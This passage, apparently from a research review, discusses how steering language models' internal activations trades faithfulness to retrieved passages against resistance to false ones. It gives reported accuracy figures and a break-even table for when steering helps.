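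In October, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*. They averaged the model's internal numbers for questions alone, subtracted the average for the same questions with a false passage, and added a multiple of the difference while the model ran. On one set of conflicts, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave its stored answer from 33.7% to 56.8%, compared with 53.5% for Minder and colleagues' method. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate was 80.9% with the simpler method and 58.6% with Minder and colleagues' method.

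Steering towards stored knowledge also made answers worse when there was no conflict. The earlier rule for warnings, *f* > *L*/(*G* + *L*), is a rough guide to when steering is worthwhile. Here *f* is the share of questions with false passages, *G* is the gain in percentage points on those questions, and *L* is the loss on questions the model had answered correctly without a false passage. The last column is calculated from Lou and colleagues' results.

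| Question set | Gain, *G* | Loss, *L* | Steering helps if *f* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 68.1 | 2.0 | 3% |
| MacNoise | 13.8 | 19.2 | 58% |
| CounterFact | 3.2 | 11.2 | 78% |

The loss could be different if the prompt included a correct passage, but the spread from 3% to 78% is a strong argument against using one fixed setting for every question. A better system would choose the setting for each question, perhaps based on the model's confidence before it reads the evidence. Minder and colleagues leave that for future work.

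Lou and colleagues also found that steering models towards context made them slightly better at following written instructions. Steering them away from it might therefore make them follow the rest of the prompt less closely, including any warning in it.

### Faithful to the context or resistant to falsehood

Steering Llama towards context raised its score on RGB from 62% to 82%. Lou and colleagues describe RGB's documents as deliberately counterfactual and count it as a success when the model uses them. Chen and colleagues, who built RGB in 2023, wrote its counterfactual test to see whether a model would reject such documents, so an answer that Lou and colleagues count as a success can be a failure on the original test.

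Training has the same conflict. If a passage says the capital of France is London, training for faithfulness rewards "London" and training for resistance rewards "Paris", so a model can't learn both from identical prompts.

The best argument for faithfulness is that a developer can define and check it. The correct output is in the prompt, so the developer can assign a reward without knowing the truth. Training for resistance requires a list of true answers, which go out of date. A faithful solver also keeps responsibility clear, because developers can trace a wrong answer to a document that someone can correct.

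The argument for training models to resist false evidence starts with the fact that they already readily give up correct answers for planted ones, as in Yang and colleagues' tests. More training to copy from passages would probably make that worse, especially if the passages are altered to contradict what the model knows. If earlier filters could judge truth, it would be reasonable to leave that task to them, but most of the filters above judge relevance or agreement, so the solver is often the last component that could reject a false answer.

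A single document can call for both approaches. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a user asks for the main argument of a newspaper opinion piece, then asks for criticisms of it. The first answer should follow the article closely, while the second should draw on outside knowledge.

It therefore seems better to train a model to use or ignore the context on request than to give it one fixed preference. Minder and colleagues' trained models did as requested for 85% to 95% of the questions, although following a plain instruction to use or ignore the context is much easier than judging each piece of evidence. The ReWOO prompt would suit such a model poorly because its instructions conflict.
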